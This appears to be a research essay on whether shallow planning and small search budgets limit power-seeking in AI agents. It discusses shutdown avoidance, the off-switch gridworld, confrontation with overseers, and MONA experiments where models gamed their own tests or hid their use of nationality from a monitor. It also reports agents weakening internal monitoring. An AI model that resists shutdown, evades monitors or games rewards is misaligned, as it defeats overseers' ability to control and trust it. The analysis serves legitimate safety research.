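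*GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) describes this bias in planners that take candidate sequences from a learned policy. The policy directs a limited number of samples toward sequences it already predicts will score well, and it may cover only some of the good options. GEM-MPC reduces the problem by dividing the samples between two policies, one that imitates the planner's past choices and one that explores around them. This widens the search, but mostly around the planner's earlier plans.

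A plan doesn't have to appear whole in the data, though. HWM's maze planner learned from episodes in which the agent moved at random for 100 steps. It joined short pieces of movement like these into much longer routes, planning up to 470 steps ahead in the long mazes and solving 83% of cases in layouts it had never seen. A planner trained on business records might similarly combine ordinary steps, such as renting servers, hiring people and borrowing money, into a plan for gaining power that no single company had followed.

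This makes it difficult to remove such plans by filtering the data. Leaving out recordings of people disabling cameras or evading oversight might make those particular actions harder to find. But many routes to power would consist of payments, contracts and programming, which developers couldn't leave out without making the planner useless for business.

Rewards in training have a similar effect. A value function trained in a simulated market, where richer agents usually earn more later, would steer even a planner with a short horizon toward wealth. If the same market heavily punished agents that broke contracts, the value function would steer the planner away from plans to break them, even when breaking them would be profitable.

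The data can also change after deployment. Hansen and colleagues' system keeps training on the results of its own planning, so a lucky discovery can become part of its guidance. With 9,000 samples, random shooting opens the door in about 0.02% of reward draws. If 10,000 copies of the agent each try once with their own rewards, there is about a 90% chance that at least one opens it. If a developer then trains a shared value function on the records from all the copies, the door could become easy for every copy to find.

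## Whether gaining power needs a long plan

In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it chooses an end state, so it has no score to guide it through the ten actions that open the door. This assumes something about the agent's objective as well as about the world. Many objectives would reward an agent for gaining power gradually, and an agent can gain some kinds of power with a single action.

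### The door with partial credit

Suppose each correct action earns 1 point as soon as the agent takes it, while end states are still worth between 0 and 1. At each step, a planner that looks only one step ahead evaluates the five actions and takes the one that earns a point. It opens the door after ten steps and 50 evaluations, then uses another 100 evaluations to find the best end state behind it. None of its simulated plans reached the door until it was one step away, so it took the first nine steps without planning to open the door.

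With partial credit, random shooting also works. Suppose the planner draws 30 random sequences before each step and executes only the first action of the best one. It chooses correctly whenever at least one of the 30 starts with the right action, so it completes all ten steps about 99% of the time, using 300 rollouts in total. Without partial credit, it had a 0.09% chance of success with 9,000 rollouts.

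The credit also changes what the agent pursues. An optimal planner rewarded only for its end state leaves the door closed in the 3% of reward draws where the best end state is on the near side. A planner that earns a point per step opens the door even in those draws.

Smaller credits can be enough if the planner looks slightly further ahead. Suppose each correct action earns $c$ points, and the wrong actions lead straight to the three near end states. A one-step planner takes the correct action only if $c$ is higher than all three near rewards, which happens with probability $c^3$. That is 12.5% for a credit of 0.5 and 0.1% for a credit of 0.1. With a horizon of two steps, a plan can collect the credit first and still end in the best near state. Collecting the credit is therefore better than stopping until the agent is one action from opening the door, when the far end states fall within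 its horizon. The planner opens the door in at least 97% of reward draws, however small the credit is.

*Depth or Description?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different kind of problem, choosing which information to gather before classifying something. In one test, a planner with a well-designed one-step score did as well as a search over the full horizon. Looking further ahead on a fixed budget could also make results worse. A three-step search limited to 4,096 simulated transitions per decision fell back on the one-step choice whenever it couldn't complete a three-step plan, and on one task it did 38 points worse than a two-step search.

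### Short plans that add up

An objective gives this kind of credit if, at every step, it counts resources, running time or the number of systems an agent can control. An agent that scores states by its bank balance needs foresight only if it has to spend money before it can earn more. Suppose a machine costs \$100 and earns \$5 a day. Buying it leaves the balance lower for 19 days and level on the twentieth, so a planner that scores only the balance needs a horizon of at least 21 days to buy it. If the score also counts machines at their purchase price, a horizon of one day is enough. An agent that starts with \$1,000 will then buy ten machines and keep reinvesting what they earn. Its wealth will double roughly every two weeks, although it never plans more than a day ahead.

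Receding-horizon control can turn a series of short plans into a long course of action, but only while every stage scores well enough within the horizon. A single stage whose benefits come after the horizon could stop it.

An agent can gain power that its objective doesn't include. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to increase a person's power. The robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world, and hands over the ones the person can use. It keeps the rest because handing them over would delay opening the next box. If each box held ten switches and the person could use four of them, then after five boxes the robot would control 30 switches and the person 20. The robot would use its switches only if that helped it open the next box.

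Designers often add partial credit on purpose because it helps agents learn faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth $M$ points and returns to the common state. If $M$ is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, repeating the cycle earns about 0.97 points per step. If the designers mistakenly assign the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent can earn 5 points per step by staying there but only about 1.03 by repeating the cycle. It therefore stays there forever, losing 1 point per step by the designers' real standard, the worst possible result.

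The same mistake can enter a reward function learned from people's choices, because people often choose something for what it will let them do later. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case, a standard learning method counts this expected future benefit as immediate reward. Money is an obvious candidate for the same confusion, though their example isn't about power. A planner that valued money this way might keep accumulating it and never spend it on what people wanted.

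### Power one action away

An agent often doesn't need a long plan to stay switched on. If one of its five actions leads to shutdown, four-fifths of random first actions avoid it, so even a very small search will find plans that keep the agent running. The same is true of keeping a resource the agent already has.

Surprisingly, opening the door in the example gains the agent nothing by Turner and colleagues' POWER measure. POWER is 103/104 in the starting state and slightly lower, at 100/101, behind the open door, because the agent can no longer reach the three near end states. The large change comes from a single wrong action that throws away the agent's options and lowers POWER to 1/2.

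Sub-optimal POWER counts only what a planner's own plans can achieve. For a planner that can't find the door, it is 3/4 at the starting state and about 0.99 behind the door. Whether power is distant therefore depends on the planner's abilities as well as the environment.

Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much one reversible step can change POWER. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

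$$|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a step that the agent can immediately and reliably undo changes POWER by at most 0.01. Raising POWER by 0.4 through such steps would take at least 40 of them. A larger change in a single step has to come from one that the agent can't immediately and reliably undo, such as shutdown.

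An action available now can also have a benefit that comes much later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that people may shut down, and that can remove this risk by confronting them at some loss to itself. Whether confrontation is worthwhile for the agent depends on the size of that loss, the chance of shutdown and the discount rate.

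A made-up case shows that the planning horizon matters in a similar way. An agent earns 1 point for every step it is running and faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each step. It can remove this risk immediately by giving up 10 points. Without discounting, removing the risk gains it an average of only 0.4 points over ten steps, but about 37 over a hundred. The gain exceeds the 10 points given up only if the planner's horizon is at least 49 steps. The plan is easy to sample because it contains just one unusual action, but a planner with a shorter horizon still wouldn't choose it.

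*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves a related result for agents that learn a goal in training. With a higher discount factor, a larger share of the goals compatible with an agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking control of the world. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues suggest, without arguing for it at length, that agents which avoid shutdown will go on to accumulate resources. He thinks the argument would support a prediction of catastrophe if agents saw disempowering all of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. A planner that finds a way to stay on today might never find a way to ensure that nobody can ever switch it off. Limited search offers much more protection against plans to prevent shutdown permanently than against plans to avoid it today.

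### When power is a detour

A planner that finds extra power nearby may still have no reason to take it. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample structured like the choice between college and trade school. The direct route leads to two end states, and the detour leads to the same two plus a third. If rewards are drawn uniformly and the agent is almost perfectly patient, the detour leads to more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal in only a third of reward draws.

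The two measures disagree because POWER is an average of how well the agent does. A third option raises that average even if the agent rarely uses it. The share of reward functions that favour a route does not depend on how much the agent could gain or lose.

If the direct route offers $m$ end states and the detour adds $k$ more, the detour is optimal in a fraction $k/(k+m)$ of reward draws. With two end states on the direct route, eight extra states would make the detour optimal in 80% of draws. But a planner with a small search budget would first have to find those eight states.

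Turner and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise when an agent chooses between two routes that lead to entirely separate sets of final situations. They expect such choices to be fairly common wherever agents can take irreversible actions. Accepting shutdown is one example, since it rules out every other route.

### The off-switch task

An early experiment tested whether learning agents would disable their own off switch when it was only a few steps away. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The route leads through a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but this makes the route longer.

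In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent, while the route with the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that gets stuck loses 100 points, so the short route earns an average of −29. Pressing the button therefore earns 67 more points on average and takes only four more steps.

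Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, although pressing it would have made its score much higher. Rainbow estimates how good each action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. When the tile overrode the agent's choice, Leike and colleagues had Rainbow learn from the move that actually took place rather than the one the agent had chosen, so the interruptions gave it no reason to avoid the tile. Neither agent searched a world model, so the difference came from how the algorithms learned rather than from how far ahead they planned.

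Researchers still use the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of tests for language-model agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues on training agents not to resist shutdown in similar grids, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. They train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games, and measure success by

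$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

where $l$ is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always presses the button scores 0. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports their conclusion that the training method may be promising. It changes what the agent prefers, so unlike a small search budget it could also protect against power that is easy to find.

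### Shortening the horizon in training

Farquhar and colleagues changed training to keep agents from learning to tamper with their oversight. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a first step that leads to reward only through a later one. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent still gets partial credit, but only for steps that look useful to the overseer.

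The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. They had told the model to program badly, so that training could improve it. When a problem asked for a sorted list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on the separate set.

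The second environment was the loan task, in which a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model earned 1 point for the rewarded decision and lost 1 for the other, so it could average at most 0.4 without using nationality. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that, although the monitor detected almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality in the application, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

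The third environment was the grid in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data on neural-network agents:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one block as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

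Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so interfering with oversight didn't need a long plan. In a variant of the camera task, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the researchers could make the horizon before the agent learned to cheat. They point out that developers usually won't know how long a harmful plan has to be, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

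A short horizon doesn't rule out gaining power either. If the first steps of a longer plan also score well in the short term, an agent can take them by accident and end up close enough to exploit the rest, much as partial credit leads a one-step planner to the door. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate optimization. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer's judgment of its current action.

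A small search budget makes a harmful plan hard to find, but the planner would still rate it just as highly if it found it. MONA instead limits the training horizon, so later reward doesn't reinforce the plan's first step, even if the agent tries the whole plan during training.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained ones, almost by definition, because they can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as useful. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. MONA agents can still outperform an expert whose judgment provides the approval, but the researchers don't recommend the method for current systems.

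Much also depends on the quality of the approval. In the camera results above, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath instead used approval that a simple model had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat.

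### Experiments on planning depth and power

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a planner's depth or search budget and measured whether the agent gathered resources or avoided shutdown. The camera task comes closest, but it varied the horizon in training and measured cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) found that systems cheated more as they spent more steps optimizing a piece of code, and that the gap between their scores on public and private evaluations widened, but it didn't measure power either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*), but these were language-model agents and the incidents didn't test planning depth.

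The off-switch grid would suit such an experiment because researchers could count how often a planner presses the button. With an exact model and an exhaustive search, a planner with a horizon of 8 to 11 steps would at first choose the short route, while one with 12 steps would choose the longer route that includes the button. A planner that sampled moves at random could miss the longer route even with a 12-step horizon. If exactly one sequence of moves completed each route, 9,000 random samples would find the 8-step route about 13% of the time and the 12-step route about 0.05% of the time. A planner that set out on the short route might still press the button later if replanning along the way brought the rest of the longer route within its horizon.
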